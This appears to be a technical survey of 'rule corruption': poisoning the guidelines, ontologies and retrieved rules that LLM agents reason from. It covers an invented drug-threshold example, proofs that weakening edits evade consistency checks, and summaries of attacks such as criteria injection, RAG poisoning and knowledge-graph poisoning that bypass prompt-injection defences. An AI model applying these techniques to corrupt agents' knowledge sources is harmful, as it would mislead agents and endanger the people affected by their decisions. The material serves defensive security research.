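# Corrupting rules rather than facts in the knowledge sources AI agents reason from

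## Rules, facts and the sources agents reason from

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and looking up information. Much of what it looks up is either fact or rule. A *fact* is a statement about a particular thing or case, such as one patient's test result. A *rule* is a general statement of what follows from facts, such as a diagnostic criterion, a definition, a class hierarchy or a clinical guideline. An agent needs both to reach a decision, so an attacker who wants a wrong decision can tamper with either.

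*Rule corruption* is an unauthorised change to a rule, or to an agent's understanding of where the rule applies, that leaves the facts unchanged. The best-known attacks on agents' sources plant false facts instead, and a common defence checks retrieved statements against evidence or other documents. A corrupted rule may pass this check because all the statements about individual cases can still be true.

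### Where an agent's knowledge comes from

The simplest arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two steps. A retriever first converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, scores their similarity, and picks the few closest texts. The model then uses the question and those texts to write an answer. One store in the paper's tests held 2,681,468 texts, and the retriever selected a handful by their similarity to the question, without assessing whether they were true or authoritative.

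Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* that those texts do two jobs. Some supply facts, such as a product's attributes. Others supply the criteria for choosing an answer from the facts, such as a catalogue's rules for classifying products. Both appear side by side in the model's input as plain text.

A knowledge graph is a more structured store that holds statements in the form entity, relation, entity ("metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes"). Agents increasingly query such graphs through tools, many of which follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside data and software. *mcp-proto-okn* (2026) uses the protocol to give AI assistants access to more than 30 scientific knowledge graphs. The assistant writes a query in SPARQL, a query language for graphs, runs it and interprets the result.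 But *AutoSchema* (2026) points out that an agent cannot write a reliable query until it knows how the graph represents the concepts in the question. An *ontology*, the formal definition of the classes and relations that a knowledge base uses, often specifies this. In *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (2026), one ontology joins the records of 11 separate manufacturing systems. So an agent relies on general definitions even when it queries a graph only for facts.

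The split between rules and facts is easiest to see in guidelines. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) write a clinical recommendation as a function, Y = f(X). The facts are X, the list of patient variables. The rule is f, the decision logic, which they build as a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the patient is 65 or older. Y is what the guideline prescribes.

Some systems handle rules and facts in separate software. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, in which a language model reads the clinical record and fills in the patient's values. An ordinary program then applies the guideline, and the model writes a treatment plan within the options the program returns. On one benchmark, MedDEx reached 96% agreement with the guideline's conclusions, compared with 84% for the best method that left the rule to the model. On another,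 the gain was under half a point. The program's advantage is that it always gives the same decision for the same inputs, but it would also apply a wrong number in the rule file as consistently as a right one.

An agent without the right rule can fail even when there is no attacker. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that audit medical records, notes that an agent can retrieve the patient data correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because it lacks the policy that governs the case.

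### T-Box and A-Box

Knowledge engineers distinguished rules from facts decades before language models. In description logics, the family of formal languages underlying the web's standard ontology language, the *T-Box* holds general definitions and the *A-Box* holds statements about individuals. Baader, Horrocks and colleagues liken the T-Box to a database's schema and the A-Box to its data in *An Introduction to Description Logic*.

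In an example from *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012), the A-Box contains the fact Mother(julia), meaning that Julia is a mother, and the T-Box contains the rule Mother ⊑ Parent, meaning that all mothers are parents. A reasoning program can derive from these that Julia is a parent, although nobody entered that statement. If someone replaced the T-Box rule with "all mothers are grandparents", the program would derive that Julia and every other mother on file are grandparents, even though the A-Box was unchanged.

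### An invented example: drug X

Suppose a guideline tells clinicians to withhold drug X from any patient whose kidney-function score is below 30. A hospital's agent applies the guideline to 1,000 patients, 40 of whom score at least 15 but less than 30. An attacker changes the threshold from 30 to 15.

The old rule withholds the drug from patients with a score s < 30, and the new rule withholds it only when s < 15. The 40 patients with 15 ≤ s < 30 therefore get a drug they should not have. Decisions for all other patients stay the same, and every patient record remains true. To cause the same 40 wrong decisions by falsifying facts, the attacker would have to raise the scores in 40 records.

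The saving depends on how many patients score between 15 and 30. If none do, editing the rule has no effect. Harming one particular patient takes one edit whether the attacker changes the rule or falsifies the patient's score, but falsifying the score doesn't affect anyone else's treatment.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) ruled out the diabetes medicine metformin for patients whose estimated glomerular filtration rate, a kidney score calculated from a blood test, is below 30. Traiwanatham, Jantarapootirat and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility*, calculated that score for 46,788 Thai patients with diabetes and found that 933 (2.0%) scored between 15 and 29, half the share in the drug X example. A threshold of 15 might not look odd to someone skimming the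 rules, since the hospital screening tool in *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* has alert thresholds of 30 for metformin and 15 for morphine in the same table.

### Ways to corrupt a rule

Changing a number is the plainest method. There are others, here applied to drug X:

- Change the threshold or the wording: 30 becomes 15, or "withhold" becomes "consider withholding".
- Add an exception: the 30 stays, and a new clause lifts it for patients who have taken the drug before.
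- Stretch the scope (the set of cases to which a rule is stated to apply): the agent uses a laxer limit, written for a different drug, to decide about drug X.
- Alter a definition or a class hierarchy: a different formula now produces the kidney score, or drug X drops out of the class of drugs that the limit covers.
- Exploit a precedence rule, meaning a rule that decides which of two conflicting statements governs: a forged "revised edition" wins because later versions replace earlier ones.

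Only the first of these requires changing the sentence that contains the 30. After any of the others, someone who compared that sentence with a trusted copy would find nothing wrong.

Written policies commonly include exceptions, so a forged one is hard to notice. A sample policy in *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, has 32 rules, six of which are exceptions. One of the six waives another rule once the user has supplied a business registration number and the system has confirmed receiving it.

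Stretching a rule's scope need not involve a false statement. Fan and colleagues give an example from Android licensing. Most Android software is under the Apache 2.0 licence, while patches to the Linux kernel inside it are under GPLv2. A document that states the kernel rule and its limits is accurate, and it correctly answers a question about kernel patches. But if a model also reads a second accurate document, on how Android depends on the kernel, it may answer GPLv2 when asked which licence covers most Android software. Fan and colleagues say that a rule applies to a task only if the rule's documented scope covers the scope of the answer requested. The kernel rule covers only kernel patches, so it does not apply to the question about Android as a whole.

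A natural experiment shows the effect of altering a definition. In 2021, kidney specialists revised the standard equation for the score, for good reasons. When Traiwanatham and colleagues replaced the 2009 version with the new one, 8,855 patients (19%) moved to a milder stage of kidney disease on the same blood tests. For 257 of them, the score rose from below 30 to 30 or more, crossing the metformin limit even though the limit itself had not changed. A malicious change to the formula would work in the same way.

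Designers have good reason to include precedence rules that let newer documents override older ones. Courts overrule precedents and security patches make old warnings obsolete, and a system that ignores these changes will give stale answers. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a search over 2,300 documents in which the note announcing a software fix ranked 420th for a question about the flaw, so the system reported the flaw as still open. But an attacker who can forge a date or a notice of replacement can give a document whatever priority the system gives newer ones.

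### What the attacker must be able to do

At a minimum, an attacker needs to be able to add a document. Zou and colleagues list Wikipedia edits, fake news stories and malicious websites as ways to do this, and cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents are open to malicious editing. Fan and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can insert a few documents but has no control over the question, the existing documents, the retrieval software or the model. Such an attacker cannot carry out the simple form of the drug X edit, because the genuine guideline, with its 30, is still in the store. The attacker can still add an exception, widen a rule's scope or forge a later edition. For the attack to work, the retriever must then fetch the new text, and the model must follow it over the old.

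Someone with write access to the store can overwrite the 30 in the guideline file, the graph, the ontology or the program that executes the rules. That store then has no competing version, though copies may survive elsewhere. Software can have write access too. In the manufacturing system described in *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads*, a language model drafts new query tools, and the system saves those that pass a check against the ontology.

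An insider may already have permission to make the edit, so a defence that checks only where a statement came from would struggle to catch it. Zou and colleagues mention insiders as a route into private company databases, where outsiders cannot post anything.

The attacker can do all this without access to the model or the user's prompt, and without knowing who the 40 patients are. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on questions known in advance from attacks with a broader target, such as any question users may ask later. The drug X edit is one of the broader attacks. By the survey's count, 31 of 64 attack papers had a broad target (some of them concern stealing data), compared with only 2 of 56 defence papers.

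### False facts, injected commands and blurred borders

A false fact misstates something about one case. In Zou and colleagues' running example, a planted text names Tim Cook as chief executive of OpenAI, and the model repeats the claim. The error is in the text and can be found by checking a reliable source on OpenAI's management.

An injected command, usually known as prompt injection, is text hidden in a document that tells the model to do something its user did not ask for. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) contrasts this with attacks on the criteria a model uses. It defines such an attack by three conditions: the task instruction stays unchanged, no injected text directly commands an answer or a new task, and the final answer differs from the one the model would otherwise have given. In the paper's example, an email contains a supposed update that narrows the definition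 of spam to messages with active links. The model still sorts spam, as its user asked, but lets through a spam message that has no links. Here the false rule is in the email being classified, whereas in the drug X case it is in the guideline, which the agent has much better reason to trust.

These distinctions are not always clear. "The guideline's threshold is 30" is a fact about a particular document, and *ContextNest* (2026), which tests what happens when outdated versions of company standards reach a model, reasonably counts numeric thresholds among its "facts". The same sentence acts as a rule when an agent uses it to decide 1,000 cases rather than to answer one question about the guideline. Because the threshold is also a fact about the guideline, a fact-checker with an authentic copy could catch the change from 30 to 15, but one with only the patient records could not.

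Formal logic does not separate rules from facts any more firmly. Krötzsch and colleagues show that "Julia is a mother" can be rewritten as a general statement about the class whose only member is Julia, and conclude that the division between A-Box and T-Box has no deeper logical meaning. The division is still a very useful convention.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines guidance that was once valid but now overturns correct answers, even though none of it is fabricated. The agent reads the same words whether an attacker put the superseded edition back into the store, which is rule corruption, or a careless administrator never removed it, which is a maintenance failure. In 2016, the FDA replaced one measure of kidney function with another in its metformin labelling, opening the drug to patients whom the old labelling had excluded. An attacker might make the same kind of change. The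 FDA's change was legitimate because the agency had evidence for it and the authority to set the rule, but an agent cannot establish either from the rule's wording alone.

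## How far one changed rule reaches, and when it causes a contradiction

When an attacker lowers drug X's threshold from 30 to 15, decisions change for 40 patients, but every patient record stays true. Logic alone determines how many conclusions such an edit changes and whether a program that searches for contradictions can detect it.

### Counting the conclusions that change

Write F for the facts and R for the rules, and let Cn(R, F) be the set of conclusions about particular cases that follow from the two together. An attacker replaces R with R′ and leaves F alone. The *reach* of the change is the set of conclusions gained or lost:

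- gained: whatever is in Cn(R′, F) but not in Cn(R, F)
- lost: whatever is in Cn(R, F) but not in Cn(R′, F)

For drug X, F is the 1,000 kidney scores and R is one rule, "if a patient's score is below 30, withhold drug X". Lowering the threshold to 15 removes 40 "withhold" conclusions. It adds none, because neither version of the rule can produce a "give" conclusion. If the hospital also has a rule "give the drug unless some rule withholds it", the change adds 40 "give" conclusions as well, and the reach is 80.

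In a class hierarchy the reach can be larger, because members of a class also belong to every class above it. Suppose class C has n instances and an attacker adds the rule C ⊑ D, where D has k classes above it. Each instance of C now belongs to D and to the k classes above D, so the rule can add as many as n(k + 1) conclusions. With 500 medicines in C and two classes above D, one added line creates as many as 1,500 false memberships, while falsely placing a single medicine in D creates at most three. Deleting an existing rule C ⊑ D removes memberships in the same way, except for instances that belong to D by some other route.

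An honest mistake in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that anyone can edit, gives an idea of how many contradictions one error can cause. In August 2024, Doğan and Patel-Schneider searched it for classes that fall under two *disjoint* classes, meaning two that editors had declared to have no members in common (*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, 2024). They traced these conflicts to 14,480 "culprits", the highest classes at which a conflict appears, and 10,656 of those came from this one mistake. Editors had used "gene" for both a sequence of bases, which is abstract, and a physical molecule, so thousands of kinds of gene counted as both abstract entities and concrete objects.

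*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an attack as changing a knowledge graph G into G′ so that the agent reaches different conclusions, though its reasoning over G′ stays internally consistent. This definition concerns the conclusions the agent actually reaches, whereas Cn contains everything that follows logically. The two should match for a program that executes every rule. A language model may miss some consequences and draw conclusions that don't follow, so the logical reach of a changed rule is only an estimate of its effect on an agent.

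### What a consistency check looks for

A set of statements is consistent if at least one possible state of affairs makes all of them true. Logicians call this a *model*, and a reasoning program checks consistency by determining whether a model exists. An inconsistent knowledge base entails the answer "yes" to every yes-or-no query, as Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2024) note in *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*. For drug X, both "withhold" and "give" would then follow for all 1,000 patients.

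A contradiction can arise only if some statements rule something out, such as a declaration that two classes are disjoint, meaning they share no members, or a cardinality limit like "each drug has at most one kidney threshold". A class hierarchy can also contain an *unsatisfiable* class, one that can have no members. In Wikidata, "bow" was a subclass of both "gun" and "draft weapon", which editors had declared disjoint, so formally there could be no bows. General definitions with a flaw like this can remain consistent until someone adds a member of the class, such as a particular bow.

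Many graphs use a different kind of check, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a web standard from W3C. A SHACL program checks a graph of data against a separate graph of "shapes", which describe what the data should look like. In the standard's example, a shape for people permits one social security number in a fixed format, requires any employer to be listed in the data as a company, and allows no other properties. The program reports Alice, whose number ends in a letter, and Bob, who has two numbers. It reports Calvin twice, for an employer not listed as a company and for a birth date, which the shape doesn't allow.

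A shape for drug X might require exactly one threshold, a whole number between 0 and 120. If an attacker added a 15 beside the genuine 30, the program would report two thresholds, just as it reported Bob's two numbers. But if the attacker replaced the 30 with the 15, the data would still fit the shape.

### Why many corrupted rules pass

A set of *definite Horn rules* cannot contradict itself, however badly someone has corrupted the rules. Each rule has the form "if A and B and … then C", with one conclusion and no negation anywhere. The drug X rule has this form, and so does "all mothers are grandparents". Imagine a world in which every conclusion that such rules can express is true: the hospital withholds the drug from everyone, and every mother is a grandparent. No rule fails in this world, because a rule fails only when its conditions hold and its conclusion does not. The world is therefore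 a model of any set of definite Horn rules. Fodor's university lecture slides, *L12 Definite Logic Programs Models*, give a stronger result, that each such set has a unique smallest model. To get a contradiction, an engineer must add a constraint, such as "no patient may have both a 'give' and a 'withhold' decision".

An attacker who only deletes statements from a consistent theory will not be exposed by a contradiction, however many constraints the theory contains. Most ontology languages are *monotonic*, which Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, defines to mean that adding knowledge never removes an earlier consequence. If the statements left after a deletion were inconsistent, the same contradiction would follow from the original theory, so the original could not have been consistent.

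The same argument covers weakening, which means replacing a statement with one that it already implies. Any model of the original statement is also a model of the weaker one, so the replacement cannot reduce the set of interpretations that satisfy an ontology. *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (2017) uses this property to repair broken ontologies by replacing troublesome axioms with weaker ones.

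The drug X edit weakens the rule. "Withhold below 30" implies "withhold below 15", because everyone who scores below 15 also scores below 30. Adding an exception for patients who have taken the drug before also weakens the rule, and removing drug X from the class of drugs that the limit covers is a deletion. An attacker who wants a protective rule to stop applying can always weaken it or delete something it depends on. Strengthening a rule is riskier for the attacker. Raising the threshold to 60, to deny patients a drug they need, produces new "withhold" conclusions, any of which might contradict something already in the knowledge base.

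Constraints are also statements, so an attacker can delete them first. In Wikidata, 13,520 of the 14,480 culprits violated one statement, which says that abstract entities and concrete objects are disjoint. Deleting that statement would remove those culprits from the list but leave the error about genes in place.

The attacker also benefits from the *open-world* assumption made by OWL, the web's standard ontology language. Under this assumption, a statement absent from the knowledge base may still be true. After the edit, no rule settles what to do about the 40 patients, so an open-world reasoner treats the matter as unknown and finds no contradiction. A *closed-world* check treats whatever is absent as false. Like some tests of rule sets, it could require a decision for every patient and report 40 gaps. SHACL treats Calvin's employer in this closed-world way, whereas an OWL reasoner with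 the axiom "every employer is a company" would infer that the employer is a company.

Agents can make a similar allowance for missing evidence. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues took a production graph that describes source code in 42 million nodes and planted a non-existent function that supposedly cleaned user input before it reached a database. They report that an agent searched the related work records and found nothing to corroborate the function. The agent reasoned that not all code changes appear in such records, and continued to believe that the code was safe.

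The result about deletion changes when the system uses default rules, because weakening a rule can then cause a contradiction. A default rule draws a conclusion unless something blocks it, so adding information can remove a conclusion and the logic is no longer monotonic. Take the default "give drug X unless some rule withholds it" and the constraint "no patient with a diagnosis of severe kidney disease may receive drug X". Suppose a patient with that diagnosis scores 20. With the threshold at 30, the rule withholds the drug and blocks the default. If the threshold is lowered to 15, nothing blocks the default, so the system concludes "give", which violates the constraint. Without the constraint, the default makes the attack worse, since it turns 40 undecided cases into instructions to give the drug. *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* states that many notions from classical logic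 are of limited value for default rules, so tools for tracing contradictions do not carry over automatically.

### Redundancy

The constraint in the last example exposes the edit because it restates part of what the threshold was meant to enforce. Without such overlap, a consistency check has nothing to compare the corrupted rule with.

Suppose the hospital pharmacy keeps its own table, which also gives drug X's threshold as 30, and the ontology allows each drug only one threshold. After the attack, the guideline gives 15 and the pharmacy table gives 30, so a reasoner reports a contradiction. This happens only if the pharmacy maintains its table independently. If a nightly job copies thresholds from the guideline, the table will change to 15 too, and the contradiction will disappear.

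Whether a changed rule causes a contradiction also depends on the form of the second statement. If the pharmacy has a rule, "withhold below 30", instead of a table entry, it doesn't contradict "withhold below 15", and a system that applies both still withholds the drug from all 40 patients. The attack then has a reach of zero, but nobody learns that it happened. An agent that retrieves only the guideline isn't protected by the pharmacy's rule and doesn't find a contradiction either.

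To test the effect of a second source, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave agents a code search tool alongside the poisoned graph. The search results showed that the planted function did not exist. With the graph alone, all three models accepted the function every time. With both tools, two models never accepted it, and the third did in two of eight valid trials. There were only about ten trials per model, but the change is large. An attacker could respond by planting matching source code, but they point out that this requires write access to a second, better guarded system.

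More redundancy also brings more false alarms. If a genuine revision reaches the guideline a week before it reaches the pharmacy table, the reasoner reports the same contradiction an attack would cause. Large collections are often inconsistent to begin with. Polleres, Hogan and colleagues, in *RDFS & OWL Reasoning for Linked Data*, call inconsistency "quite normal" across the web's linked data, because some datasets introduce it accidentally or maliciously and because publishers disagree. Some of the methods they describe consider where on the web each axiom appeared.

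### How often checks catch tampering

In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how much redundancy a consistency check is likely to find. Their system picks a small set of facts from a knowledge graph for a language model to read. For each fact, the check works out what the other facts imply about the same two entities. If Sam is Mia's parent in one fact and Mia is Sam's sister in another, the check reports a conflict.

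The check caught at least 99.8% of injected contradictions using hand-written rules about family relations, and 83% to 100% using patterns learned from the graph. But most of these contradictions were designed to come with a second chain of facts joining the same two entities. In the facts selected for two sets of questions written by people, only 2.5% of the fact mentions between named entities had a second chain. Larger selections contain more second chains. When another system picked 100 facts per question, 92.7% of the selections had at least one fact with a second chain. In the small selections, the check also flagged 27.6% of the mentions that had a second chain but no confirmed error.

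A wrong statement already in the graph was much harder to catch. Jwa and colleagues replaced a relation or an entity in the graph before their system selected its facts. This caused undetected wrong answers to 97.9% of the questions about family relations, and to 41.1% and 43.1% of the questions in two other sets. These tests corrupted facts but left the rules for combining relations intact. The check depends on those rules, so corrupting them would disable it or, worse, make it flag the true facts.

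A different experiment tested how well ontologies catch faulty database queries. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, took correct queries to UniProt, a large protein database, and introduced faults that changed the answers. They then compared each query with several ontologies, including the one that UniProt's own experts publish. This table shows what the experts' ontology caught:

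| Fault in the query | Faults tested | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 2,986 | 77.4% |
| Item swapped for one of a different type | 6,413 | 55.3% |
| Constant swapped for another of the same type | 1,554 | 3.1% |
| Change of meaning, such as "smallest" to "largest" | 245 | 0% |

Changing a 30 to a 15 is most like swapping one constant for another of the same type. The ontology is good at detecting type errors, so it is unlikely to catch attackers who keep the types in a graph correct. It also flagged 15% of the correct queries. On agents' own answers, Orzechowski and colleagues found that the experts' ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong ones and 16.8% of the right ones, hardly better than flagging at random. When two annotators examined 32 of its false alarms on these answers, they agreed that 17 came from terms the ontology didn't declare and 11 from reading its axioms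 as closed-world constraints. Disjointness axioms flagged nothing that other checks had missed.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) tested a looser consistency check as a defence against its own attacks on GraphRAG, a form of RAG in which a language model first builds a knowledge graph from the documents. The check generated three answers to each question and looked for disagreement in their reasoning. It stopped roughly 10% of attacks on geographic and medical data and was ineffective on cybersecurity data. All three answers drew on the same retrieved material, so they often reached the same wrong conclusion.

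None of these experiments directly tests consistency checking against rule corruption by corrupting an ontology's general axioms and counting how many of the changes a reasoner detects. The proofs about Horn rules and weakening show that whole families of edits will pass, but not how common those edits would be among real attacks. The low catch rates for same-type swaps and changes of meaning suggest that a reasoner might also miss many corrupted axioms, but those rates come from checking queries against a sound ontology.

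### Finding the clash and choosing a repair

When a check reports a contradiction, someone has to find the statements responsible among what may be tens of thousands. *Axiom pinpointing* automates the search. It looks for a *justification*, a minimal set of statements that produces a given result, here the contradiction. If any statement is removed from the set, the rest no longer produce that result.

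The simplest method in Peñaloza's survey starts with the whole knowledge base and tries removing each statement in turn. If the contradiction remains without a statement, the program discards it for good. Otherwise it puts the statement back. After one pass, with one consistency test per statement, only a justification is left. For drug X it would contain three statements:

1. The guideline's threshold for drug X is 15.
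2. The pharmacy table's threshold for drug X is 30.
3. Each drug has only one threshold.

Finding every justification is harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the knowledge base.

The list greatly narrows the search, but it doesn't show which statement the attacker changed. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) proves that deleting any one member of a minimal conflict resolves that conflict. Here, deleting any of the three statements makes the knowledge base consistent, but only deleting statement 1 removes the forgery. Deleting statement 2 completes the attack, because it removes both the genuine threshold and the evidence that something was wrong. Deleting statement 3 leaves both thresholds in place, and the agent will use whichever it retrieves.

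Always trusting the constraints wouldn't solve this. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found cases in Wikidata where the disjointness statement was the mistake. Editors had divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft with no overlap, which left no place for a seaplane. Doğan and Patel-Schneider conclude that a person has to examine the entries to choose a fix, and sometimes has to consult the editors who know the subject.

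Some systems leave the choice to a language model. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts a graph about models of the forces between atoms. After each SHACL report, a language model repairs the graph using the original sources, and the cycle repeats until the graph conforms to the shapes. Consulting the sources is sensible because they contain information that the report lacks. But for drug X, the graph would conform and the cycle would stop whichever threshold the model deleted.

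Another approach scores each statement's share of the blame. One measure of inconsistency counts the minimal conflicts in a knowledge base, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) relates this measure to its own scores for database facts. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors, can divide that count among the statements. If the statements are added one at a time in random order, each statement in a conflict is equally likely to be the one that completes it. Each statement in a conflict among m statements therefore gets 1/m of a unit of blame for that conflict.

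If we assume the one-threshold rule is correct, only the 15 and the 30 can be to blame for the conflict over drug X. Each gets a blame score of 1/2, because the measure treats them symmetrically and uses no information about which is genuine. *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* (2021) also splits the blame evenly in an example with two rules.

The tie breaks when one side has more documents. If five independent documents give 30 and the forged guideline gives 15, there are five conflicts, each between the forgery and one genuine document. The forgery scores 5/2 and each genuine document scores 1/2. But if the attacker plants five documents that give 15 and only one genuine document gives 30, the scores are reversed and the genuine document gets the most blame. Blame scores like these work as a vote, so an attacker who can easily add documents can win. One version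 of the repair method in *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* has the same weakness, because it picks its "bad axiom" from those that occur most often in a sample of minimal conflicts. Another version picks an axiom at random.

It also takes a lot of computation to score rules. Bienvenu and colleagues study a simpler Shapley score based only on whether a conclusion follows. In some lightweight ontology languages, a program can efficiently score the facts behind a simple query if it takes the general axioms as given. If it must score the axioms too, the problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) shows that reasonable Shapley-based measures can disagree, so there is no single correct score to compute.

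Engineers can resolve the ambiguity in advance by marking some statements as protected. The method in *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) splits the ontology into a fixed part and a repairable part, finds all the justifications for an unwanted conclusion, and removes at least one repairable statement from each. If the pharmacy table and the one-threshold rule are in the fixed part, the program has to delete the forged 15. But hospitals might well protect the official guideline instead, since it is more authoritative, and then the program would have to delete the pharmacy's 30.

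## Experiments that put false rules into retrieved text

Logic shows which conclusions would change if a program applied a false rule faithfully. But the rule might never reach a language model's input, or the model might rely on what it learned in training instead. Several of the experiments below test only whether the retriever fetches a planted rule, or only whether the model follows one already in its input.

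### False criteria in the text being judged

Liu and colleagues tested whether models follow a false rule once they have read it. Their Criteria Attack adds a false criterion to the end of a text that a model is classifying, like the email with the narrowed definition of spam. The attack is automated:

1. An attacker's language model reads labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam, and lists criteria that would justify each label.
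2. A clustering program groups the near-duplicates and keeps 20 representative criteria.
3. The attacker's model checks the target text against the criteria for its true label and keeps the ones that the text fails.
4. A template presents one or two of these as the only standard for that label, adds a supposed chain of reasoning, and arrives at the wrong answer.

Step 3 usually finds something because the criteria are rules of thumb. Spam often has an impersonal greeting, but some spam greets its recipient by name. A model that accepts the rule "only emails with an impersonal greeting are spam" will let those emails through, even if it has every fact about them right.

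The tests covered spam in 1,000 emails, toxic remarks in 1,000 Wikipedia comments, and negative opinions in 2,000 film reviews. Five open-weight models each served as attacker and as victim: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-3.2-24B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. The attack success rate is the share of texts that the victim classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

Liu and colleagues compared the attack with six others that inject commands. One of these, the Combined Attack, combines a fake earlier answer with an order to ignore previous instructions. Another, the Topic Attack, leads up to its command with a long invented conversation. The table shows success rates against Qwen3-4B, first with no defence and then with a warning in the prompt that the text may contain planted instructions.

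| Attack | Spam | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria Attack | 92.7% → 86.9% | 89.9% → 85.4% | 78.2% → 77.4% |
| Combined Attack | 100% → 64.2% | 55.2% → 7.5% | 13.8% → 1.8% |
| Topic Attack | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The warning had little effect on the Criteria Attack. Two other prompt defences, reminding the model not to obey commands in the text and repeating the task after the text, did no better on the whole. The Topic Attack also got past all three defences every time, so an attacker doesn't need a false criterion to get past a warning. The Topic Attack was less reliable on Gemma-3-27B, where the warning cut its success rate on film reviews from 99.9% to 45.6%, while the Criteria Attack's success rate stayed above 93% on every task with every prompt defence.

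Some pairings went much worse for the attacker, such as GPT-OSS-20B on toxic comments and Qwen3-30B on film reviews. But every victim had at least one task on which some attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time. The attacker doesn't need real examples. Criteria collected from 1,000 artificial emails worked on 97.9% of the real ones, with Gemma-3-27B as the victim.

When Liu and colleagues left out the fake reasoning and added only the false criteria, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B fell to 59% on spam, 62% on toxic comments and 35% on film reviews. When they kept the fake reasoning but picked criteria at random, without checking that the text failed them, the rate fell to 42% on film reviews but was still 90% on spam. So on spam, the model may often have been copying the conclusion it was shown rather than applying the rule.

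### Whether false criteria are a form of prompt injection

Liu and colleagues consider their attack different in kind from command injection, and they tested it against two defences that train models to resist injected commands. StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected commands.

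| Task | Criteria Attack, StruQ | Topic Attack, StruQ | Criteria Attack, SecAlign | Topic Attack, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 12.3% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Film reviews | 56.1% | 7.2% | 22.8% | 3.4% |

The StruQ results support their view, since the Criteria Attack beat all six command-based attacks on all three tasks. Another test, in which the user's prompt asked for something extra, such as an answer in JSON format, also supports it. Gemma-3-27B was evidently still doing the user's task under the Criteria Attack, since it produced the JSON 98% of the time, compared with at most 49% under the command-based attacks.

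The results are less favourable with SecAlign, where the attack did no better than the Topic Attack on toxic comments and clearly worse on spam. The template's wording is also hard to reconcile with the paper's condition that no injected text directly commands an answer. The template marks the criteria as an instruction, attributes them to the system's settings, and states which label the email should receive. The version without fake reasoning fits the condition better but is much less successful.

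As tested, the Criteria Attack looks like a prompt injection whose content is a rule. An email has no authority to define spam, so a model that treated the email purely as data would be immune. But an agent retrieves a guideline to adopt its criteria, so an agent that ignored every rule in retrieved text couldn't use the guideline. The case for a separate class of attack is therefore stronger for knowledge bases than for the emails and reviews that Liu and colleagues used.

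### Getting a false rule into the model's input

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tested the retrieval step instead in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*. In their simulation, a language model directs drones, ground vehicles and a robot guarding the gates of a military site. Before each decision, a retriever picks the three most relevant rules from a knowledge base of 60 rules covering workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities.

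The attacker can add rules but can't change existing ones, and doesn't know what operators will ask. Each planted rule therefore uses words found in most commands, such as machine names and words for gates and patrols, and orders everything to one gate. With one planted rule, the retriever fetched it for 17 of 20 test commands. With five, an average of 2.65 of the three rules retrieved were planted, and adding more made little difference.

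The 85% figure is a retrieval rate, because Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as failed whenever a planted rule reached the model's input, whatever the model then did. For the command "Secure all the gates", the model would have received the planted rule alongside a genuine one requiring at least one machine at every gate, and it might have followed either.

They also built a detector, which checks each retrieved rule in two ways. The first learns a boundary around the genuine rules' embeddings, the lists of numbers that the retriever uses to compare texts, and flags anything outside it. The second uses the three categories. For a rule r, it finds the distance to the nearest rule in each category c and takes the spread between the largest and smallest:

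spread(r) = max over c of d(r, c) − min over c of d(r, c)

The detector flags any rule whose distances to the three categories have a spread below 0.17. A genuine rule should be close to its own category and far from at least one other, which makes the spread large, while a planted rule that mixes the vocabulary of all three should be about equally far from each. The detector caught all 24 planted rules with no false alarms.

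That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Solanki and colleagues tested the detector on the same rules they had used to set its threshold. They placed the threshold in the gap between the genuine rules, which all scored above 0.20, and the planted ones, which all scored below 0.15. The formula, as written, also treats each genuine rule as its own nearest neighbour in its category, at a distance of zero. This inflates the rule's spread, an advantage that a genuine rule added later would not have.

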